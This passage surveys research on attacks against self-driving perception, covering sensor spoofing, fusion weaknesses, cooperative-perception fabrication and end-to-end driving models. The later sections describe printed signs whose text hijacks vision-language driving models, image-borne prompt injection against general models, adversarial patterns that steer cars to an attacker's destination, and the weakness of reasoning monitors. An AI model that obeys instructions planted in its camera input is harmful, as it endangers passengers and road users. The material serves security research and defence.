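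No experiment pointed the light at two cameras at once, but a shared failure is plausible. The attack doesn't need exact synchronisation or details of how the camera merges its exposures, and identical cameras mounted side by side would receive almost the same pulses. Rear cameras would not have the light in view. The attack doesn't target cameras that capture all their exposures simultaneously, so a manufacturer could reduce the risk by mixing camera types.

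Range limits the attack more. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 s. In daylight, the change in brightness stayed below about 8%. The attack is therefore most worrying for slow or stationary cars at night.

### Where fusion places its trust

Designers of fusion systems have to choose when to combine the data. Early fusion combines raw data or simple features before most of the interpretation. For a camera image I and a point cloud PC, the input to the shared network is

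F = [φ_camera(I) ; φ_LiDAR(T · PC)]

T converts LiDAR positions into image positions, each φ extracts simple features, and the semicolon means the two sets of features are placed side by side. Mid-level fusion processes each sensor's data in a separate network and then merges the intermediate results. In both designs, training determines how much each sensor influences the answer, and engineers can't easily work this out from the weights.

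Late fusion produces a separate list of objects from each sensor before combining the lists. The software projects every LiDAR box into the image and matches it to a camera box if the two overlap enough. It then applies written rules to any box that comes from only one sensor. Engineers can inspect these rules, but an attacker who knows them can also plan an attack that gets around them.

Some systems work in a cascade, where the bounding boxes from the camera image determine which LiDAR points the next network examines. If the camera misses a pedestrian, that network never processes the points that would have revealed the person, so the LiDAR cannot correct the mistake.

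### An object that both sensors miss

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a single way to fool both sensors. They changed the shape of objects because shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR points, whereas a sticker changes only an object's colours. They used the gradients of the camera and LiDAR networks to choose how to reshape computer models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, moving points on the surfaces by about 3 cm on average.

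The tests covered four combinations of camera and LiDAR networks from open driving software. In each of 100 recorded scenes, the object was 7 m ahead, about the braking distance at 25 miles an hour. An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the object, so no late-fusion rule could have detected it. The success rate was at least 91% for every object and combination, and 100% for the cone and the bench. Random dents of a similar size worked on only 8% of cones, so ordinary damage is usually not enough.

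In a simulator, Baidu's Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and never hit a normal one. The physical evidence is more limited. A LiDAR on a real car missed a printed block in 107 of 108 frames, but the team lost access to the car before it could also test a camera. In a scale model with both sensors, the altered cone went undetected at 18 of 20 positions.

The attacker needs full knowledge of the networks, although shapes made for one combination worked on the others about 75% of the time. Smoothing the input reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making the system miss normal objects, and retraining one camera network on altered objects reduced it to 69%. An attacker who designed the shape to get past these defences would probably succeed more often.

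The study covered only late fusion with written rules. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng et al., 2024) tested six networks that learn to fuse camera and LiDAR data, and reported that patches aimed at the camera alone compromised all six. A working LiDAR therefore doesn't necessarily correct the camera.

Adding radar might help, but Cao and colleagues only discussed this option. Khan and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues have since built objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at once and get past redundancy checks.

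### Agreeing on the wrong distance

Fusing camera and LiDAR data stops some attacks. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first simulated ordinary LiDAR spoofing, which makes a fake object appear in the LiDAR data where the camera shows nothing. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion networks in this test. The fourth, EPNET, was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

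The team then designed an attack that is consistent with the camera image. A single camera shows the direction of a car but not its distance, so the car's box in the image corresponds to a pyramid in space, called a frustum, that widens with distance from the camera. False LiDAR points added anywhere inside the frustum line up with the real car in the image, and the fusion software may then conclude that the car is where the false points are. In one example, 20 false points placed 7 m behind a car outweighed the 238 real points on the car.

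All eight algorithms, three that use only LiDAR and five that combine it with a camera, were vulnerable. For cars 15 to 40 m away, the attacker could create a false object in nearly 100% of cases. At 35 m, the attack could also hide about half the real cars from every algorithm except EPNET. These figures assume the attacker uses the best of many combinations of point count and distance. An attacker on the road can't try them all, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

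The attack can also mislead a tracker. In a simulated motorway scene, five false measurements within one second made the car ahead seem to accelerate away. A car with adaptive cruise control would then speed up towards it.

In the physical test, the victim was stationary and carried an old LiDAR without the random pulse timing that now makes precise spoofing much harder. A radar measures distance directly and might expose the false position, but the study didn't include one.

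### One phantom for two sensors

An attacker could also make the same phantom object appear to both the camera and the LiDAR. Khan and colleagues simulated this by pasting a pedestrian into a camera image and adding matching points to the LiDAR scan. The network detected the phantom pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the same scene. On the road, an attacker would need an infrared projector and a LiDAR spoofer to produce the two signals.

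Khan and colleagues' result is weak evidence about fusion. They show only one example, and they describe PointPillars, the network they used, as a fusion model, while Hallyburton and colleagues list it as using only LiDAR. If Hallyburton and colleagues are right, the false points fooled the network without any help from the picture of the pedestrian. A test with only the false points would have shown whether the picture mattered.

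*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) reports a larger simulation of the same kind, with an 85.5% success rate on 400 recorded scenes. It also inserts the false data directly, without attack hardware. In practice, infrared filters in car cameras block much of the projected light, the beam weakens over distance, and a beam that is too strong saturates the sensor. Khan and colleagues estimate that the two signals must also be synchronised to within 10 to 50 ms. A car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 m in 50 ms.

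### When radar backs up the camera

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five public designs that fuse camera and radar data. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate distances across the image. The researchers class DORN as late fusion and the others mostly as mid-level fusion. They tested no early-fusion design because they found none with public code.

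The team disturbed one sensor at a time in recordings from nuScenes. Of the eight camera disturbances, three used blur to imitate a dirty lens, four used motion blur to imitate the effect of sound waves that disrupt a camera's stabiliser, and one imitated an extra lens that enlarges or shrinks part of the view. The three radar disturbances falsified distances by up to 200%, removed up to 70% of the points, or added up to 50% more.

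The table gives the result at the strongest setting. It shows the change in mAP for the first two designs and, for the other three, the average distance error as a multiple of the error on clean data.

| Disturbance | RADIANT | CRN | RC-PDA | Cam&mmWave | DORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: Gaussian blur | −25% | −25% | 2.3× | 5.2× | 2.0× |
| Camera: median blur | −25% | −25% | 2.9× | 5.0× | 2.1× |
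| Camera: bilateral blur | −21% | −21% | 2.4× | 2.8× | 1.7× |
| Camera: vertical motion | −25% | −25% | 2.7× | 5.1× | 4.3× |
| Camera: horizontal motion | −25% | −25% | 2.3× | 4.5× | 2.2× |
| Camera: radial motion | −25% | −25% | 3.4× | 4.8× | 2.5× |
| Camera: rotation | −25% | −24% | 2.9× | 4.4× | 4.5× |
| Camera: extra lens | −26% | −23% | 2.1× | 3.8× | 1.8× |
| Radar: false distances | −4% | −8% | 1.2× | 1.1× | 1.2× |
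| Radar: missing points | −3% | −3% | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| Radar: ghost points | −2% | −7% | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× |

(The study gives two sets of results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the one with the smaller error on clean data.)

The detection scores level off at about 25% below normal, whatever the camera disturbance, probably because the team altered only the front camera's images and nuScenes cars have six cameras. If the score covers all six views, the front view may have become almost useless while the other five stayed intact. A loss of 25% would then greatly understate the danger to a car driving forwards.

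These designs resist radar attacks largely because they rely little on radar. A radar delivers few points, and the detectors often keep only those that fit an object the camera has already found. This filters out ghosts, but it means that radar can't replace a failed camera. The study used generic disturbances that weren't optimised against the networks, so it doesn't show how the designs would cope with a carefully designed radar attack or with attacks on both sensors.

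### Checking sensors against each other

A consistency check compares two measurements of the same thing. For the distance to an object, Zhou and colleagues suggest a measure that is essentially

e = |d_camera − d_radar| / (σ_camera + σ_radar)

where d is each sensor's distance and σ its estimated uncertainty. If the camera puts a car at 30 m, give or take 3 m, and the radar puts it at 20 m, give or take 0.5 m, e is 2.9. The system raises an alarm above a chosen threshold, say 2. The alarm doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so Zhou and colleagues suggest also comparing both with a prediction from earlier frames.

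Reliability-weighted fusion gives the less certain sensor less influence. A standard rule weights each measurement by 1/σ². In this example, the radar gets 97% of the weight and the combined distance is 20.3 m. However, an attack can make a network both wrong and confident. If the camera's stated uncertainty falls to 0.1 m, the camera gets 96% of the weight and the combined distance becomes 29.6 m. This also raises e to 17, so the consistency check would catch the error even though the weighting does not. Zhou and colleagues only propose these mechanisms, which have no reported error rates or running times yet.

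Researchers have measured some related checks:

| Check | Missed attacks | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure filter for HDR cameras | 0 of 756 | 0% | 109 ms per picture |
| Detector for a blinded depth camera, full data | 11% | About 22% | Not reported |
| Same detector, tuned threshold | 0% | 4% | Not reported |
| Shadow-Catcher against frustum attacks, four fusion networks | 58–91% | 64–97% of real objects rejected | 3–21 ms per object |

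Before the camera merges a series of exposures, the exposure filter by Domeke and colleagues discards one whose brightness doesn't fit the rest. It cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%, but the test used simulated night scenes in which only the longest exposure was corrupted. The unoptimised version takes 109 ms, which alone exceeds a 100 ms deadline. Flickering lamps could also cause false alarms on a real street.

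The detector for blinded cameras comes from Tsai and colleagues, who shone a laser at the depth camera of a small test car. They chose the better threshold using the same samples on which they reported its errors, so the 0% and 4% error rates are probably too low.

Shadow-Catcher's designers had reported more than 94% accuracy. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the original tests using the true positions of objects, which a car on the road doesn't have. Two other defences did no better, missing at least 90% of frustum attacks. A third compares camera and LiDAR data directly. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that it would also fail because the false points are consistent with the image, but they didn't test this.

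Checking that cameras agree has a similar limit. *AD²* (2026) proposes a network that compares overlapping camera views at two successive moments, which could reveal interference with one camera's data. But a printed patch is a physical object in the scene, so it appears in every overlapping view and the views agree.

### Can an attacker use the fallback?

Once a check has found a faulty sensor, the car can continue with the others. Tsai and colleagues tested a fallback on their small car by tampering with its perception software. The car detected the change in 0.03 s by comparing the files with a stored fingerprint, restored the trusted files in another 0.002 s and later stopped correctly at a stop sign. These times don't apply to attacks on sensors, because every new frame of sensor data is different and has no stored fingerprint to compare it with.

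A car that falls back on one sensor also loses the benefit of the vote. In the three-sensor example, its failure rate returns to 10%. An attacker could disable the sensor that is easiest to disturb and then fool the one the car relies on instead. Researchers have not yet tested this two-step attack on a complete car, but parts of it have worked.

In all ten trials, the attacker's pulsed light triggered a built-in safety response in the Wyze camera, which switched to its spotlight or infrared mode as if the scene were too dark. Steady light and randomly timed flashes never triggered the switch.

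CARLO is a more dangerous example because it gave attackers a new way to hide a car. This LiDAR defence rejects a detected car if too many laser points seem to have passed through it. Hallyburton and colleagues added false points behind real cars, and CARLO rejected the real cars as phantoms. The attack worked more than 40% of the time at 50 m.

A safer design could slow the car as soon as a check fails, but delete an object only on much stronger evidence. An attacker could still cause needless braking or strand the car, but could no longer use the check to hide a pedestrian.

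### Other cars as extra sensors

Cooperative perception, in which cars share sensor data by radio, adds sensors that the owner doesn't have to buy. Another car can detect objects hidden from the first, and it sees the scene from a different angle, so a laser aimed at the first car's LiDAR probably won't affect it. A stop sign with an adversarial patch may still fool both cars if they run similar networks.

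The main new risk is a participant that sends false data. Besides causing delays, as CP-FREEZER does, it can report a car that doesn't exist or send altered features that make a real one disappear. A digital signature can prove who sent a message, but not that its contents are true.

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024), Zhang and colleagues reported that data-fabrication attacks succeeded in more than 86% of simulated cases. As a defence, honest cars also exchange maps of the space they see as free or occupied, and contradictions between the maps expose the false data. In simulation, the method detected fabrication with 91.5% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

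The check works only where views overlap. Cooperation is most valuable in places that a car can't see, but there the car has no observations of its own to compare with the message. If two other cars disagree about such a place, the receiver can't tell which is right. An honest third car could break the tie, but on a quiet road there may be none within radio range. One attacker might also pose as several cars and outvote the honest ones, unless the network prevents anyone from using more than one identity.

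A car can limit the damage from false messages by using messages from others only to become more careful. A reported pedestrian behind a lorry is a good reason to slow down, and if the report is false, the car loses a few seconds. A message that the road is clear should never override the car's own detection of an obstacle.

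## Does anything change when one large model drives the car?

Many of the checks described so far compare boxes, tracks or distances from separate parts of the software. Some newer driving systems produce few such intermediate results, because a single network does most of the processing that turns camera images into the car's path.

### From camera images to a path

Engineers train an end-to-end driving network as one system. It typically takes in camera images, the car's speed and a navigation target, and outputs waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. A simple controller turns the waypoints into steering, acceleration and braking. Training determines how the network represents the road internally, so there may be no list of objects for another program to check.

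*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes two designs. One keeps specialised modules within an end-to-end system. The other uses a single vision-language-action model, which extends a vision-language model, the kind of network that answers questions about pictures. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, write such a model as

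(r, τ) = f(v, t)

where v is the camera input, t is a text command, r is the model's written reasoning and τ is the path it plans. They studied Alpamayo, a family of such models that the chip maker NVIDIA has published for developers of self-driving cars.

Researchers ran all the attacks below on models they could download or query, so the results don't show how the private software in a robotaxi or a car on sale would respond.

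### Signs that act as commands

A model that reads text may also follow it as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses this to override a driving model's decisions with signs that people can also read. A language model proposes short phrases and gets feedback on which ones changed the driving model's answer. A search then picks the combination of phrase and colours that works on the most pictures. The attacker sees only the driving model's answers and the instructions its developers gave it.

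For the driving task, the team used DriveLM, which asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera views and then asks for an action. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5, a smaller open model. The pictures were real street photographs from nuScenes, and the team added the signs digitally. (The drone tasks in the same study used simulated scenes.)

GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer in 81.8% of cases on the photographs used to design the signs and in 81.9% on new photographs, where the rate without a sign was 2.1%. InternVL gave it in 51% of cases on new photographs, but also in 33% without a sign, so the sign accounts for less than half of the 51%.

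The wording of the signs mattered more than their colours. When the goal was to make the car proceed, well-chosen phrases in plain colours worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time, while poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked 58% of the time. Optimising both raised the success rate to 84%. The team also gave examples of signs in Chinese and Spanish that worked.

In a physical test, a second robot blocked the path of a small robotic car. When the second robot carried a printed sign, GPT-4o's output directed the car to proceed in 88% of cases, compared with 4% without the sign. One answer included the possibility of a collision but gave the sign as a reason to think it was safe to proceed.

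Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models that nobody had tuned for driving, and they scored the models' recommended actions, so their results don't show that cars on sale are vulnerable. A real car may have a map, an emergency brake or another system that overrides a bad recommendation.

Newer general-purpose models still often follow instructions placed in images. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that such instructions succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it didn't test driving. Making a car ignore all text isn't a good solution, because the car sometimes has to follow a sign held up by a road worker.

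### Driven to the wrong destination

In *Beyond Crash*, the attacker drives about 12 m ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car. The screen shows one of five patterns, each designed to make the victim steer by a certain angle. A rear camera records how the victim responds, and software changes the pattern when the victim drifts from the attacker's route.

The team tested this in the CARLA simulator on 39 routes with one to three junctions. A hijacking counted as successful if the victim came within about 6 m of the attacker's destination before a time limit. The victims were SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and TCP, a smaller network without a language model. The attack succeeded against each model on 34 of the 39 routes (87%). Some of the failures were due to simulator crashes, so they are not evidence that the models resisted the attack.

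In the main tests, the attacker has the model's weights or a similar model. Patterns made for one version of TCP also worked on two others, keeping the victim on 79–100% of the attacker's route, but the versions are closely related. The physical test used a toy car indoors, with a phone as the screen. The patterns turned its steering an average of 20° left and 13° right, but the test didn't include a route to a destination.

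The team also tried local gradient smoothing, the filter that dampens busy textures, on TCP. It added about 10 ms per frame and lowered the attack's success rate from 92.9% (13 of 14 short routes) to 64.3% (9 of 14). The difference is only four routes, and on those the victim car still completed 98–99% of the attacker's route before drifting away near the end, so a passenger would still end up in the wrong place.

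The attack doesn't falsify the car's satellite position, so the car could compare that position with its planned route and alert the passenger after an unexplained turn. *Beyond Crash* recommends checks that combine vision with maps and satellite positions, but doesn't test them.

### Fewer places to check

AdROD's on-demand mode starts when a tracked object suddenly disappears. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out that many consistency checks need bounding boxes or classification scores, which end-to-end systems don't provide.

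Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable substitute. They corrupted Alpamayo's text commands with odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, as a poor speech recogniser might. In 50 simulated driving clips, this made the car stray substantially further from the recorded path in 72% of cases with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with version 1.5. Changes in the reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in the path, so a monitor that checks the reasoning could miss a dangerous path, although it might catch an obvious contradiction like the one in the robotic-car test.

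Engineers can also add a safety check outside the network. Sahu and colleagues compared two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1.1 km simulated route. Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its actions. When an attack blurred every 11th camera frame, Transfuser's driving score fell from 100 to 36, but Interfuser's fell only from 74 to 70. When the attack blurred every frame, both scores fell below 2.

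Even without an attack, the controller made Interfuser stop unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Interfuser scored 100 in some runs under attack, higher than it did without one, so small differences in score on this one route mean little.

### Slow answers that can get slower

Large models can be too slow for driving even without an attack. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence on Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving, using a desktop GPU. Without the defence's prompt-correction step, the system processed one frame every 2.2 s (0.46 frames a second), during which a car at 50 km/h travels 30 m.

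The correction step lowered the speed to 0.44 frames a second, a delay Peng and colleagues consider negligible. The delay is small relative to the total processing time, but it adds about 100 ms per frame, as much as the entire deadline many researchers use for perception.

Not every large driving model is this slow. Many systems compute all their waypoints in a single pass, so the amount of computation is roughly fixed. If a model has no non-maximum suppression or tracker, attackers also can't overload those stages with phantom boxes.

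A model that writes out its reasoning has a different weakness. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it generates a stop signal, so its running time is roughly

T = T₀ + n · t

where T₀ is the fixed part, n is the number of tokens and t is the time per token. If T₀ is 100 ms and t is 10 ms, 20 tokens take 0.3 s in total and 200 take 2.1 s. Teymoorianfard and colleagues measured a strong linear relationship of this kind on Alpamayo 1. When they could try many corrupted commands per scene, they made the reasoning much longer in 25% of scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 10% with version 1.5.

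An attacker may be able to slow the model through its video input alone, without using the text channel. *VidDoS* (2026) adds a fixed pattern to every video frame to make a video model write longer answers. In its simulated driving system, a new decision can't start until the previous one has finished, so the delays from longer answers accumulate.

Gu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of generated tokens, much like limiting the number of boxes. But if a model plans the car's path only after it finishes reasoning, stopping it early may leave the car without a new path. The car would then need a simpler planner that can take over in time.

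### What counts as a wrong answer?

The test-oracle problem is harder for a driving model than for a detector, because a detector either finds a pedestrian or misses one, while a driving model may have several safe paths to choose from. Burbano and colleagues ran DriveLM 11 times on each original picture and treated its most common answer as correct. Their success rate therefore measures how often a sign produced the attacker's answer, but not whether the original answer was safe. Teymoorianfard and colleagues also compared the model's reasoning with its own normal output, because their dataset contained no reference reasoning.

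Counting crashes isn't enough either. In *Beyond Crash*, hijacked cars averaged 44 hard-braking events, compared with 97 when the same model drove the same routes without an attack. Neither group ran a red light, although the hijacked cars failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs. The hijacked cars would have scored better on a test that measured only smooth driving. Testers also need to check whether the car is going where the passenger asked.

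### Do larger models resist crude tricks?

A model that interprets the whole scene might recognise a junction even if stickers hide the stop sign, and some measurements fit this idea. Burbano and colleagues tested a conventional adversarial patch against a drone model that had to choose a safe rooftop. A patch covering 5.5% of the image changed the model's choice only 10% of the time, and one covering 64% did so only 40% of the time. They attribute this resistance partly to the model's step-by-step reasoning. Alpamayo also largely ignored malicious commands when the text was clean.

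*Off the Rails* (2026) found that patches with random textures had no systematic effect on four end-to-end planners. This is weak evidence that the planners understand scenes better than ordinary detectors do, since random patterns rarely fool those detectors either. A patch optimised to cause collisions raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of the planners on one recorded drive. Those rates would fit one and two collisions in six runs, so the sample may have been very small.

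Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, report stronger evidence against the idea. They placed patches on a simulated bus shelter and a roadside billboard, and tested three vision-language models built for driving. The models recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 74–76% of frames, compared with 4–6% without a patch. The wrong recommendations lasted six to eight sampled frames in a row, or three to four seconds at the study's sampling rate. The attack needed only the models' answers, but it took about 6,000 queries per patch.

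Fernandez and colleagues didn't test a conventional driving system, so we can't tell from their results whether these models are more or less vulnerable than conventional ones. *Beyond Crash* compares the two kinds more directly, and SimLingo's language model brought no visible benefit over the smaller TCP. Scene understanding may help against crude tricks, but there is little sign that it stops an attacker who optimises a pattern for the model.

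### Defences for these models

Most of the defences proposed in 2025 and 2026 add a step before the driving model or run the model again. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) takes the second approach against misleading text. It makes two versions of the picture, replacing text that may influence the answer with unrelated words, and checks whether the answers agree.

| Defence | Measured effect | Cost |
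|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing, on TCP | Hijackings cut from 13 to 9 of 14 routes | About 10 ms per frame |
| AD² attack detector | All 4,450 test samples classified correctly | 0.16 ms per check on a workstation GPU |
| Text clean-up, on Alpamayo 1 | Success in changing the reasoning cut from 84% to 43% | Almost no delay |
| NutVLM, on Dolphins | Score under the strongest whole-image attack raised from 40.9 to 41.7 out of 100 | About 100 ms for prompt correction |
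| QuISE | Recovery rate of 68–75% | Repeated answers; harm rate of 0.5–1.1% |

The AD² detector adds very little delay, but Sahu and colleagues trained and tested it on the same three kinds of camera interference and assumed that attackers don't know about it. They also tested a general anomaly detector that was not trained on these attacks. It could partly separate blurred images from normal ones, but not images with the other two kinds of interference. A new kind of attack might therefore get past the AD² detector too.

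The text clean-up for Alpamayo converts commands to lower case, removes symbols and corrects words using a short vocabulary. It needs little enough computation to use routinely, but it doesn't defend against a sign in the camera image. Teymoorianfard and colleagues say it doesn't address adaptive attacks either.

NutVLM first decides whether an image is clean, contains a patch or has been altered throughout. It covers patches with grey, and for whole-image changes, it adds words to the model's instructions. Against patches, it raised the average score from 52.5 to 56.3. Peng and colleagues tested it on questions about driving scenes, so it isn't known whether such small gains would change how a car drives.

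QuISE may be a poor fit for driving, even though it did well on general pictures. The text most likely to influence a driving decision is often a real road sign, and replacing the word "stop" could cause the error the defence is meant to prevent. QuISE also needs at least two answers from the model, which would take more than 4 s in succession at the 2.2 s per answer of Dolphins.

Simpler filters are not a dependable alternative. *Repeat-After-Me* tested strong JPEG compression, temporarily halving the image resolution, and extracting the text with a separate model. None brought the attack's success close to zero on all three general-purpose models, even though the attackers had not adapted their images to the filters.
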